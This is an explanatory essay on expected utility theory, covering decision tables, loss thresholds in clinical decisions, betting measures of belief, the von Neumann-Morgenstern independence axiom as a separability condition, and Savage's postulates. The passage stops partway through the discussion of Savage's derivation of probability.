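# Separating belief from action in expected utility theory, and why the separation is contested

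## What is separated from what in expected utility theory?

Expected utility theory describes how a person should choose when the results of the choice are uncertain. It is the standard theory of rational choice in economics, and much of modern statistics and philosophy draws on it. The person has a probability for each way the world might be, which represents what they believe, and a utility for each possible result, which represents how much they want it. A fixed rule combines these probabilities and utilities into one number for each option, and the rational choice is the option with the highest number.

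Thoma's *Decision Theory* describes several uses of expected utility theory. The theory can guide a decision or serve as a standard for judging one afterwards. It can also be used to interpret behaviour, since an observer who assumes that someone follows the theory can infer that person's beliefs and desires from what they do. All of these uses depend on treating beliefs and desires as separate, so that what a person hopes for has no bearing on what they should expect.

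### A decision table

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates acts, states and consequences with an umbrella example. Someone about to set out on a long walk must decide whether to take an umbrella. The acts are the walker's options. A state is a complete description of everything the walker is uncertain about, and exactly one state is true. A consequence is what the walker ends up with, given the act and the true state.

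| | It rains (probability 0.6) | It does not rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered (utility 5) | dry but encumbered (utility 5) |
| Leave the umbrella | wet (utility 0) | dry and free (utility 10) |

Since the statistician Leonard Savage's work of 1954, decision theorists have usually identified an act with its row of the table, treating it as a rule that assigns a consequence to every state. Taking the umbrella is a constant act, because the walker ends up dry but encumbered in every state. If a finer table divided rain into drizzle and downpour, "it rains" would be an event, meaning a set of states.

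The value of an act is the sum, over the states, of probability times utility:

EU(act) = Σ p(state) × u(consequence of the act in that state)

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

The utilities must represent more than an order of preference. Suppose that the walker's utilities are 2 for wet, 4 for encumbered and 8 for free. The order is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it has 4, so leaving it is now the better choice. The result changes because the gap between encumbered and free, which equalled the gap between wet and encumbered in the first set of numbers, is now twice as large.

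The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter, but the zero point and the unit do not. If we replace every utility u with a × u + b, where a is positive, every act's expected utility EU becomes a × EU + b, because the probabilities add up to 1. The ranking of acts therefore stays the same. Mathematicians call this change a positive affine transformation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* points out that temperature works the same way, since Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units but describe the same heat. So "twice the utility" has no more meaning than "twice as hot" does on either scale. The theory also supplies no common unit for comparing different people's utilities.

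### Losses and thresholds

Statisticians have their own vocabulary for the same rule. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, traces it to Abraham Wald, who from 1939 treated statistical problems as decisions. Wald's model has actions, states, an experiment that yields data, and a loss function, which measures how bad an action is if a given state is true. Loss is utility with the sign reversed. In the Bayesian version, the statistician starts with a prior probability, updates it on the data to a posterior probability, and takes the action a with the smallest expected loss:

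Expected loss(a) = Σ p(state | data) × L(a, state)

Wald rejected the Bayesian philosophy of probability and used priors only as a mathematical convenience. But his view of the loss function fits the division between belief and desire well. He held that someone with a stake in the result has to choose its shape, and that this choice is not a matter of mathematics or statistics.

In this scheme the data update the belief, and the loss comes in afterwards. Some newer methods use the loss in the update itself. They start from a baseline distribution and shift weight towards whatever has incurred less loss on the data so far. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, proved that the result is an ordinary Bayesian belief if and only if the loss is, apart from its scale and a term that depends only on the data, the negative logarithm of the probability that some model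 gives to the data. With any other loss, the output looks like a probability distribution over hypotheses but is a randomised rule for choosing. McAlinn and Takanashi call the first kind of result a belief posterior and the second a decision posterior, and they warn against treating decision posteriors as evidence.

For a yes-or-no decision the whole rule shrinks to a threshold. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Acting when it is not real is a false alarm, and failing to act when it is real is a miss. Set the loss of the right decision to zero in each state; this is harmless, because subtracting the same amount from every entry in one column of the table lowers both acts equally. Acting then has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L(false alarm), and not acting has an expected loss of p × L(miss). Acting is better when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

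p > L(false alarm) / (L(false alarm) + L(miss))

*Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a short proof of the same formula for medical screening. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (2025) states a version in words, in which the best action is the one whose loss if wrong, multiplied by its posterior probability of being wrong, is lowest. In the umbrella example, with the first set of utilities, carrying the umbrella on a dry day and getting wet each lose 5 compared with the better act, so the threshold is 0.5 and a 0.6 chance of rain is enough to justify carrying it. With the second set, the losses are 4 and 2, so the threshold rises to two thirds and a 0.6 chance is too low.

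Suppose Ann and Ben both put the probability of rain at 0.3. Ann is walking to a job interview in her only suit, so she assigns a loss of 8 to getting soaked and 2 to carrying an umbrella for nothing. Her threshold for taking the umbrella is 2 / (2 + 8) = 0.2, so she takes it. Ben is walking to the gym and assigns a loss of 2 to each. His threshold is 0.5, so he leaves the umbrella behind. Ann's expected loss is 1.4 with the umbrella and 2.4 without; Ben's is 1.4 with and 0.6 without. They agree about the chance of rain but choose differently because their losses differ. Only the ratio of each person's two losses affects the choice, so multiplying both of Ann's losses by ten would change nothing, and nobody has to compare her units with his.

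Doctors use this reasoning to decide when to treat. Quintana, Schmid and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* that patients and clinicians can have different treatment thresholds for the same predicted risk. A clinician who would accept nine needless treatments for each needed one should treat at any risk above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

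Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates a patient's risk of ovarian cancer. They score each outcome by the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer found and treated, 5 for needless surgery and 0 for a healthy patient left alone. Missing a cancer is therefore 80 points worse than treating it, and needless surgery is 5 points worse than leaving a healthy patient alone, so the threshold for surgery is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. The threshold that produced the fewest misclassifications in their data was 31%. A patient with a predicted risk of 15% would have surgery under the 6% threshold but not under the 31% threshold, although the model's estimate is the same. Wynants and colleagues conclude that the threshold is not part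 of the model and that a statistician cannot determine it from the data.

Their formula needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that among patients given a 30% risk, about 30% have the disease. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* gives an example of miscalibration in which a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for intervening is one third. An overconfident model reports a risk of 0.229 for a group whose true risk is 0.40, and the group goes without the intervention it should have had, even though the losses were correct.

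### Three claims in one

The separation of belief from desire involves at least three claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject the others.

The sum-of-products claim is that the value of an act is a sum with one term for each state, where each term is a probability times a utility and does not depend on the others. What the walker gets if it rains adds the same amount to the total whatever they would have got if it had stayed dry. Theorists call this additive separability. Someone who cares about the spread of the possible results, or gives special weight to the worst one, has reason to deny the claim. So does someone who thinks there is no single probability to put into the product when the odds are unknown.

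The invariance claim requires that the probability of a state not vary with the act or with how much is at stake, and that the utility of a consequence not vary with the state in which it occurs. Carrying an umbrella does not affect the chance of rain, so the table meets the first condition. That condition fails when an insured driver takes less care on the road. Ann would violate the claim in another way if dread of ruining her suit made her think rain more likely.

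The utility half is harder to satisfy than it looks, because carrying an umbrella in sunshine may be more annoying than carrying it in rain. If so, "dry but encumbered" is not a single consequence. Thoma describes the usual repair, which is to add detail to the consequence until nothing else about the state or the act would change how the person values it. The philosopher James Joyce states this as a rule. Suppose, though, that someone prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c. The theory forbids this cycle, but if consequences can be described as finely as one likes, the first a and the last a can be treated as different consequences, and the cycle disappears. If such redescription is always allowed, the theory rules out very little.

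In some medical cases, the difficulty of separating probability from utility lies entirely in how the problem is described. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) point out that the standard treatment threshold assumes that probability and utility are independent. This assumption fails for recurrent blood clots, because a new clot both defines the disease and is the harm that treatment should prevent. The clot enters both the probability and the utility, so a change in one changes the other. They instead treat the underlying condition as certain and ask whether the risk of a new clot without treatment exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the fraction of clots that treatment prevents.

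The identification claim is that an observer can recover both factors, uniquely, from a person's choices. A single choice is not enough. Someone who sees Ann take an umbrella and Ben leave his cannot tell whether they differ about suits or about the weather, since Ann would act the same way if she shared Ben's losses and thought the chance of rain was 0.7. Savage proved that a rich enough set of preferences, if it obeys certain axioms, fixes both a probability and a utility. The proof needs the invariance claim in some form, because choices depend on the product of the two factors, and a product of 12 can come from 3 × 4 or from 2 × 6. In Richard Jeffrey's rival theory, the permitted changes of scale alter probability and utility together, so the same preferences can fit more than one pair. A person might therefore have a definite belief and a definite utility even though no record of their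 choices could show which pair they have.

### Measuring belief by betting

The oldest method of identification holds utility fixed and infers how strongly a person believes something from the odds at which they will bet on it. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy arrived at this method independently in the 1920s.

Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, explain the idea with a bet between John and Patrick. Patrick will pay John $100 if some event occurs, and John must name a price for the bet. John's probability for the event is 0.25. He would gladly pay $10, so his willingness to pay that much reveals little about his probability. Patrick may therefore swap roles after John names the price. If John says $10, Patrick can swap, and John then holds $10 against a one-in-four chance of owing $100, an expected loss of $15. If John says $40, Patrick keeps the roles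 as they are, and John again expects to lose $15. John avoids an expected loss in both roles only if he names $25, so he should name that price. Dividing it by the $100 prize gives his probability.

The same device gives a reason for beliefs to obey the laws of probability. Suppose that John prices a $100 bet on rain at $25 and a $100 bet on no rain at $85. Patrick sells him both for $110 and pays him $100 whether or not it rains, so John is certain to lose $10. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Ramsey and de Finetti proved that, at least for finite collections of events, a person's prices rule out a Dutch book exactly when they satisfy the rules of probability.

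Pawitan and Lee acknowledge that the game requires John to have an exact price in mind and not to care which side of the bet he is on, and Patrick to bring no private estimate of his own. The sums must also be small compared with John's wealth, so that each extra dollar is worth as much to him as the last. In 1937 de Finetti called the idea that bets reveal probabilities "trivial and obvious", but he came to share some of these concerns. *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, by Berkovitz, recounts that he later feared that the uneven value of money would distort the measurement and that facing a bookie would give people a reason to hide their real opinions, and that he eventually preferred another method. Berkovitz takes these fears as evidence that de Finetti regarded betting as an instrument for measuring an opinion that already exists, since the betting price could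 not distort the probability if the two were the same thing.

Ramsey had a way to avoid money altogether. His method uses two consequences, one better than the other, and an "ethically neutral" proposition, meaning one whose truth the person does not care about for its own sake. The person chooses between two gambles. The first gives the better consequence if the proposition is true and the worse one if it is false, and the second swaps the consequences. If the person is indifferent, then p × u(better) + (1 − p) × u(worse) equals p × u(worse) + (1 − p) × u(better), which can hold only if p, the person's probability for the proposition, is one half. The calculation does not require knowing how much better the better consequence is. It does require that the truth of the proposition not change the value of either consequence, so choosing an ethically neutral proposition already assumes the invariance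 claim.

In the money version, the bettor's utility is given and the bet reveals the probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern instead took the probabilities as given and used a person's choices among gambles to find the utility.

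## How is utility derived when probabilities are given, and why is independence a form of additivity?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern presented their theory of utility in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and derived it from axioms in an appendix to the second edition (1947). In their theory, people choose among lotteries, which are options whose consequences have stated probabilities. Everyone accepts these probabilities, as they would accept the odds on a fair roulette wheel. The prize in a lottery may be a ticket for another lottery. The probabilities then multiply, so a one-half chance of a one-half chance of a trip to London is a one-quarter chance of the trip.

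Economists now usually state the theorem with three axioms about a person's preferences. The ordering axiom requires that, for any two lotteries, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them, and that if they prefer P to Q and Q to R, they also prefer P to R.

The continuity axiom applies when someone prefers P to Q and Q to R. It requires that a mix of P and R be better than Q if the chance of R is small enough, and worse than Q if the chance of P is small enough. If R is death, the person must therefore accept some risk of death to get P instead of Q. This is less reckless than it may sound, because the risk can be as small as one likes, and people already accept a small risk of death when they drive across town to save a few dollars on shoes. Someone who thinks death infinitely worse than any expense violates the axiom, and no finite utility for death can represent that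 attitude.

The independence axiom says that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which is preferred. Write λP + (1 − λ)Q for the lottery that yields P with probability λ and Q otherwise. Then, for every P, P′ and Q and every λ above 0 and below 1:

P is at least as good as P′ if and only if λP + (1 − λ)Q is at least as good as λP′ + (1 − λ)Q

By the theorem, a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if they rank all lotteries by expected utility, Σ p(x) × u(x), for some utility function u on the prizes. The function is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

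### Building the utility scale

Suppose Clara has won a travel agency's competition. The possible prizes, from best to worst, are a trip to Paris, a trip to London, a book of theatre vouchers and nothing. We assign a utility of 1 to the Paris trip and 0 to getting nothing.

We can find Clara's utility for London by offering her a choice between London for certain and a spin of a wheel that yields Paris with probability p and nothing otherwise. If p is 0.95 she spins the wheel, and if p is 0.3 she takes London. Continuity guarantees a probability in between at which she is indifferent. If that probability is 0.7, her utility for London is 0.7. The same procedure with the vouchers gives, say, 0.2.

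Clara cannot be indifferent at two different points. A 0.8 chance of Paris and a 0.7 chance of Paris share a 0.7 chance of Paris and a 0.2 chance of nothing. They differ only in the remaining 0.1, which is Paris in the first lottery and nothing in the second. By independence, Clara must prefer the first.

Now let her choose between two new lotteries. One offers an even chance of London or the vouchers, and the other offers a 40% chance of Paris and a 60% chance of nothing. She finds London exactly as good as a 0.7 chance of Paris, so by independence we can put that chance in London's place without making the first lottery better or worse. We can likewise replace the vouchers with a 0.2 chance of Paris. The only prizes left in the first lottery are Paris and nothing, and the total chance of Paris is:

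0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45

This sum is also the lottery's expected utility. The second lottery has a 0.40 chance of Paris, so Clara should prefer the first. On this scale, any lottery's expected utility is the chance of the best prize that she would accept in exchange for it. Her two judgements of indifference, about London and the vouchers, are enough to settle her preferences among all lotteries of the agency's four prizes.

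### Straight and parallel lines

*The Early Debates*, part of the HET Website's online history of economic thought, uses a diagram that the economist Jacob Marschak published in 1950 to show what independence does. Applied to three of Clara's prizes (nothing, London and Paris), the diagram has the chance of nothing on the horizontal axis and the chance of Paris on the vertical axis. London has the remaining chance. The possible lotteries form a triangle, with London for certain at the bottom left corner, nothing for certain at the bottom right and Paris for certain at the top. A mix of two lotteries lies on the straight segment between them.

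Suppose that Clara is indifferent between two lotteries, P and P′. If we mix each of them half and half with P′, the first becomes the midpoint between P and P′, and the second remains P′. By independence she is still indifferent, so the midpoint is as good as P and P′. The same argument with other proportions covers every other point on the segment between them. The curves that join equally good lotteries are therefore straight lines.

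Mixing P and P′ half and half with a third lottery R moves each point halfway towards R, so the segment between them shrinks to half its length but keeps its direction. By independence, Clara is also indifferent between the two new points. Since R could be anywhere in the triangle, all her indifference lines must be parallel.

The slope of the indifference lines is the utility gap between London and nothing divided by the gap between Paris and London, which for Clara is 0.7 / 0.3. She will be just as happy if the agency moves ten percentage points of probability away from London, seven to Paris and three to nothing. This holds whether she started with London for certain or with an even chance of London or nothing. If the lines curved or fanned out, this rate of exchange would depend on what else was in the lottery. Because the rate is constant, the value of a lottery is the sum of its probabilities,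 each weighted by the utility of its outcome.

### When a whole is the sum of its parts

Economists had met this kind of sum before, in the theory of consumer goods. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, recount that late in the nineteenth century it was usual to value a bundle of goods by adding up a separate utility for each good:

V(x₁, …, xₙ) = V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ)

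This is additive separability again, with goods in place of states. Many preferences do not fit the formula, because the contribution of one good depends on the amount of another. Left and right shoes are complements, since a left shoe is worth more to someone who has the matching right shoe. Apples and pears are substitutes if apples are worth less to someone who already has plenty of pears.

Additivity can be tested using only preferences, by checking whether each group of components in a bundle is separable. A group is separable if the person's ranking of its possible contents stays the same whatever the rest of the bundle is fixed at. Left shoes and hats are not separable as a group, because the choice between another left shoe and another hat depends on how many right shoes the person has.

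In *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, a 1959 discussion paper published in 1960, Gerard Debreu proved that passing the test is enough for additivity. Suppose that at least three components matter to the person and the preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. Then the preferences have an additive formula if and only if every group of components is separable. Fishburn and Wakker add that checking groups of two is enough, and that W. M. Gorman proved a more general result in 1968.

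A common unit for different goods can be built from exchanges that a person would just accept. Suppose Clara gets a weekly food box of bread, fish and fruit, and the unit is a small extra amount of bread. The extra fish she would just accept in place of that bread counts as one unit on the fish scale, and the extra fruit she would just accept counts as one unit on the fruit scale. The further amount of fish that is worth the same bread again marks a second unit. Because bread and fish are separable as a group, these exchanges stay fair however much fruit is in the box. Fair exchanges can therefore turn any box into an equally good one that differs from a rival box in only one component, and Clara prefers the box with more units in total. Starting with a smaller unit can make the scales as fine as one likes.

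With only two components, there is no third against which to check the exchanges between them. Suppose someone values x loaves and y fish at x + y plus the smaller of x and y. More of either is always better, so each component is separable on its own. Yet an extra loaf is worth two extra fish when there are fewer loaves than fish, and half an extra fish when there are more. No sum of a score for bread and a score for fish can reproduce these preferences.

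Debreu and Gorman assumed that every combination of components is possible. Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, point out that this is often false. For example, how much use someone can get from a durable good next year depends on how hard they use it this year. Mongin and Pivato derive the additive formula for many restricted sets of options from conditions much like separability. They observe that their result is either a characterisation or an impossibility theorem, depending on one's opinion of additivity. This is also true of Debreu's theorem, since someone who is sure that the parts of a whole interact can take it as proof that some group of components is not separable.

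### From bundles to lotteries

To see that independence is a separability condition, suppose that the agency puts prizes into ten numbered envelopes and Clara draws one at random. A lottery is then a list of ten prizes, just as a food box is a list of quantities. However, Clara receives only one of the prizes, whereas she receives everything in a food box.

Take two lists that have the same prizes in envelopes 4 to 10 and different prizes in envelopes 1 to 3. Each list is a mix. With probability 0.3 Clara draws from the first three envelopes, and with probability 0.7 she draws from the other seven, which are the same in both lists. By independence, her preference between the lists depends only on the first three envelopes, whatever the other seven contain. The same reasoning works for any group of envelopes, so every group is separable. (Savage's sure-thing principle states this condition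 for events without given probabilities.)

By Debreu's theorem, the value of a list is then a sum of ten terms, one for each envelope. Fishburn and Wakker show how to get from there to expected utility. All the envelopes are equally likely, so swapping the contents of two of them leaves Clara with the same lottery. The ten functions must therefore be the same, apart from constants that do not affect the ranking, and each can be written as one tenth of a single function u:

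V = (1/10) × u(x₁) + … + (1/10) × u(x₁₀)

If London is in seven of ten equally likely envelopes, its utility is counted seven times and contributes 0.7 × u(London) to the average. The product of probability and utility therefore comes from counting envelopes. A probability of 0.37 requires a hundred envelopes, and continuity extends the result to irrational probabilities, which no whole number of envelopes can match.

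This route needs prizes that vary smoothly, such as sums of money. Von Neumann and Morgenstern need only a few prizes because the probabilities vary smoothly instead. The two cases are still closely related, and Debreu treated both lotteries and bundles of independent components with one geometric theorem about families of parallel straight lines in a plane.

### Can outcomes that exclude each other interact?

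The economist Paul Samuelson gave a reason, which many found persuasive, to expect additivity from lotteries even though goods are so often complements or substitutes. Goods in a bundle can affect each other's value because the person has them together. A lottery gives the person only one of its outcomes, so no outcome can make another more or less useful. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already noted that the alternatives in a lottery are "mutually exclusive, so that no possibility of complementarity and the like exists". Samuelson (1952), in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom*, wrote that "much brooding over the magic words" had persuaded him.

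HET Website has a good example of the argument for independence. One agency offers a trip to Paris and another offers a trip to London, and Clara prefers Paris. Both agencies then change their offers to an 80% chance of the trip and a 20% chance of vouchers for London theatres. This gives Clara no reason to switch to the second agency. The vouchers would go well with a trip to London, but she would get them instead of the trip and could never use the two together. Rejecting independence because the trip and the vouchers are complements mistakes the lottery for a bundle in which she gets both.

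But the argument rules out only interactions between things someone has at the same time. The value of an outcome might also depend on what the person could have had instead. In HET Website's next example, the 20% prize is a ticket to a film set in Paris. Clara may enjoy the film if she chose the agency that offered London, but spend it regretting the trip she missed if she chose the one that offered Paris. The film is then worth less to her when the other possible prize is Paris than when it is London, although she can never get both the film and the trip. If this effect is strong enough, adding the film to both offers could reverse her preference between them.

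Interaction need not involve disappointment either. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, discusses the economist Mark Machina's case of a mother with one treat and two children. She slightly prefers giving it to her son over giving it to her daughter, but she most prefers tossing a coin, because that is fair. Mixing "the son gets it" half and half with itself changes nothing, while mixing "the daughter gets it" half and half with "the son gets it" produces the coin toss. Independence therefore requires her to prefer giving the treat to her son over tossing the coin, but she prefers the coin. The textbook concludes that her preferences are "surely not irrational". She values fairness, which is a feature of the whole lottery and not of either outcome alone.

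Samuelson's argument therefore assumes much of what it was meant to prove. It is a fact about the world that two outcomes cannot occur together, but the argument also needs the worth of one not to depend on the chance of the other. This second claim is about what a person may reasonably care about, and it is very nearly the independence axiom itself. Maurice Allais based his counterexample on the difference between the fact and the claim, and defenders of the axiom have since relied more on the argument that people who violate it can be led into sure losses.

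The other defence is to describe the outcomes more finely, so that "the son gets the treat after a fair toss" and "the son gets the treat because his mother chose him" are different prizes. This saves the axiom in the mother's case, but if redescription were unlimited, no preferences could violate independence, just as none could violate the ban on cyclical preferences. Redescription also conflicts with the construction of utility, which requires each prize to be available both for certain and in every lottery. Nobody can guarantee the mother that her son will get the treat by winning a fair toss. Mongin and Pivato, who restrict their own theory to feasible options, say that comparisons with impossible objects seem nonsensical.

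### How the axiom came to light

The independence axiom is not stated in von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, even in the third edition of 1953, and its absence confused readers for years. Fishburn and Wakker explain that the book assumes the axiom implicitly. Von Neumann and Morgenstern mixed "utilities" rather than lotteries, and in their usage utilities correspond to classes of lotteries that a person finds equally good. Mixing two classes makes sense only if the result is equally good whichever lottery one picks from each class, and this condition is the independence axiom for indifference.

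Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared the step with the addition of masses. The total mass of two objects stays the same if one is replaced with another of equal mass, and experiments have established this beyond dispute. Fishburn and Wakker reply that the corresponding substitution for lotteries lacks this support, since many experiments have found people violating it.

In a 1949 memo for the RAND Corporation, Norman Dalkey pointed out the hidden assumption, but few people noticed. Marschak and the mathematician John Nash published the first explicit statements of the axiom in 1950, in the same issue of *Econometrica*. In 1952, Edmond Malinvaud explained why the original theory had seemed not to need it.

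Samuelson often gets the credit for the independence axiom, but he at first opposed expected utility theory. According to Moscati (2016), in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*, he wrote three papers against it between mid-April and early May 1950 but firmly supported it by 1952. He had already derived what additivity requires for consumer goods in his 1940 doctoral thesis. Wakker, in *Elucidation that Samuelson (1940) was the first to write*, gives him priority for the general idea of an independence condition of this type.

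Samuelson and Savage changed each other's minds by letter. Savage and Milton Friedman had claimed in 1948 that a condition weaker than independence was enough for expected utility, namely that a mix of two lotteries is never better than both or worse than both. Samuelson convinced Savage that this condition was not enough. In the triangle, it makes the indifference lines straight but allows them to fan out.

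Historians differ on what convinced Samuelson in return. *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), a short essay based on Moscati's article, points to a sentence in one of Savage's letters saying that any sane person prefers an action that turns out at least as well as another in every possible event, and better in some. Fishburn and Wakker report that Savage's betting argument came first and that Samuelson later found the appeal to mutual exclusiveness more convincing.

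Savage's sentence is hard to deny, but it yields independence only if the "consequences" in it can themselves be lotteries and a person ranks those lotteries inside a mix as they would alone. Clara and the Paris film show how someone could accept the sentence for ordinary prizes and still reject independence. Fishburn and Wakker suggest that independence has exceptional intuitive appeal because it resembles a simple principle of dominance.

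### What the utility numbers measure

The numbers on Clara's scale represent which gambles she would accept. The gap between nothing and London is more than twice the gap between London and Paris, but this does not mean that going from nothing to London would please her more than twice as much as going from London to Paris. According to the encyclopedia entry *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern*, the sizes of the gaps have meaning only for lotteries.

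The difference matters most for attitudes to risk. Suppose someone prefers £100 for certain to a 20% chance of £1,000, although the gamble is worth £200 on average. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* fits this choice with utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for £100 and 4 for £1,000, which give the gamble an expected utility of only 0.8. Economists usually say that each extra pound is worth less to such a person than the one before. The textbook considers this a strange account of caution, since one person might value every pound equally and still dislike risk, while another might value each extra pound less and still love gambling. If the two make the same choices among lotteries, the theorem assigns them the same utilities, so we cannot tell them apart by their utilities.

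The sum is also only one way of describing the preferences. Squaring the expected utilities of Clara's first two lotteries changes 0.45 and 0.40 to 0.2025 and 0.16 but keeps their order. The gaps between the utilities of prizes matter inside the sum, but the totals for lotteries serve only to rank them. The economist William Baumol called this a "cardinal utility which is ordinal". The theorem therefore proves that Clara chooses as if she were adding up products, but not that she has such quantities in her mind. Moscati (2023), in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, says there is no consensus on whether utility corresponds to anything mental.

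The theorem can't be used to infer Clara's beliefs, because it assumes that she accepts the stated odds. If she distrusts the agency's wheel, she might think that an advertised 0.7 chance of Paris is really 0.6. If she is then indifferent between that spin and a trip to London, the procedure assigns London a utility of 0.7, although by her own estimate of the odds it should be 0.6. Her choice between London and the wheel would look the same if she trusted the wheel and valued London at 0.7. To correct the error, an observer would have to know her probabilities, and a horse race or tomorrow's weather has no advertised odds to start from.

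## How does Savage derive both probability and utility from choices?

Without advertised odds, an observer must work out a person's probabilities and utilities together. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954; 2nd ed. 1972), Savage showed how to do this from preferences among acts alone. He proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his seven postulates ranks acts by expected utility, and that these preferences determine both the probability and the utility.

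Savage treated the postulates mainly as standards of consistency. He wanted to use them to check his own decisions, much as people use logic to find contradictions among their beliefs. He accepted that people's actual choices often violate the postulates.

### The omelette

In Savage's best-known example, a man offers to finish an omelette his wife has started. She has broken five good eggs into a bowl. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside the bowl, and he must either use the egg or waste it.

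| | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

The columns are the states, the rows are the acts and the entries are the consequences. If the man does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelette, we can add this question to the description of the states, which makes four states. An act can also be a whole plan, so if a spoiled omelette would force another decision on him, we can replace the first act with several, such as "break it into the bowl, and have toast if it is rotten".

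### Ordering and the sure-thing principle

The notation f ≽ g means that the person likes act f at least as much as act g, and f ≻ g means that they like f more. Savage's first postulate, P1, is the ordering axiom applied to acts. For any acts f, g and h, either f ≽ g or g ≽ f, and if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h. Savage said that cyclical preferences made him uncomfortable in the same way as contradictory beliefs, and that he never found it hard to reverse one of the preferences. He also considered letting some pairs of acts be incomparable, since people sometimes feel undecided. He guessed that this would make the theory much less powerful and only a little more realistic.

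Savage introduced his second postulate, P2, with a story about a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he concludes that he should buy without waiting for the result. Savage called this reasoning the sure-thing principle, and he knew of no other principle of decision, except perhaps P1, that people accept so readily.

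The story could not serve as a postulate, because it relies on what the businessman would do if he knew something, and the theory has no definition of knowledge. Savage therefore restated the idea in terms of acts. Write fEh for the act that has the same consequences as f if the event E occurs and the same consequences as h if it does not. P2 says that, for all acts f, g, h and k:

fEh ≽ gEh if and only if fEk ≽ gEk

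When E fails, both acts on the left give what h gives, and both acts on the right give what k gives. By P2, changing this shared part cannot change the preference. We can therefore say that the person prefers f to g *given E* without mentioning knowledge.

The businessman's conclusion now follows. Let f be buying, g be not buying and R be a Republican victory. He prefers f to g given R, so f is better than gRf, the act of buying only if the Democrat wins. He also prefers f to g given a Democratic victory, so gRf is better than g. By P1, f is better than g.

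Pawitan and Lee point out that P2 itself concerns four acts, whereas the businessman considers only two, and they give an example with a race between horses A, B and C. Suppose someone would rather have $100 if A wins than $100 if B wins. We then add $100 to both bets if C wins. By P2 they should still prefer the bet that includes A, because C pays the same either way. (Daniel Ellsberg's urn, in which some of the odds are unknown, is a famous challenge to this pattern.)

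### Tastes and bets that stay the same

P3 requires a person's ranking of consequences to be the same in every event. Savage first defined a preference between two consequences as a preference between constant acts, so x ≽ y means that the person likes getting x in every state at least as much as getting y in every state. P3 then says that, for every act h:

xEh ≽ yEh if and only if x ≽ y

The event E must not be null. An event is null if the person is indifferent between any two acts that differ only when it occurs. Savage took this indifference to mean that the person considers the event virtually impossible.

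Savage tested P3 on someone going on a picnic who can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket but not both. They prefer the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if they learned the picnic would not be near water. This reversal looks like a violation of P3. Savage replied that buying the suit and buying the racket are acts, and that the consequences are experiences such as a refreshing swim with friends or sitting on a beach with a useless new racket. He argued that if we describe the consequences fully enough, learning where the picnic will be does not change how the person ranks them.

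P4 requires a person's choice of which event to bet on to be the same whatever the prize. A bet on A is an act xAx′, which gives a better consequence x if A occurs and a worse one x′ if it does not. Let y and y′ be another pair, with y better than y′. P4 says:

xAx′ ≽ xBx′ if and only if yAy′ ≽ yBy′

In another of Savage's egg examples, a man has taken a brown egg and a white egg from his icebox. We offer him a dollar if he picks one and it turns out to be good, and we promise to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens. The promise removes any other interest he has in which egg is good, so if he picks the brown egg, we can say he thinks it is more likely to be good. It would seem unreasonable for him to switch to the white egg if the prize fell to a penny. Savage acknowledged that he might not bother to think carefully for a penny, and so pretended that thinking takes no effort.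 He also noted that his definition of "more probable" leaves no room for optimism or pessimism to affect a person's probabilities.

*David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory* (Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2022) gives an example in which some prizes would lead us to infer the wrong beliefs. Someone who lives in a cold place prefers $100 to $10, and prefers a fur coat to a short-sleeved shirt. If they think a heatwave more likely than a frost, they would rather have $100 in a heatwave and $10 in a frost than the reverse. But they would want the coat in a frost and the shirt in a heatwave, so if we treated the coat as the better prize, we would wrongly conclude that they thought frost more likely. This person also violates P3, because the coat is worse than the shirt in hot weather.

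P5 requires only that the person strictly prefer some consequence to another. This excludes a person who does not care what happens, who would satisfy the other postulates but whose bets would reveal nothing about their beliefs.

### From bets to numerical probabilities

With these five postulates, Savage could define "at least as likely as". Event A is at least as likely as event B for a person who likes a bet on A at least as much as a bet on B for the same prize. P1 makes this relation an ordering of events, and P4 makes it independent of the prize.

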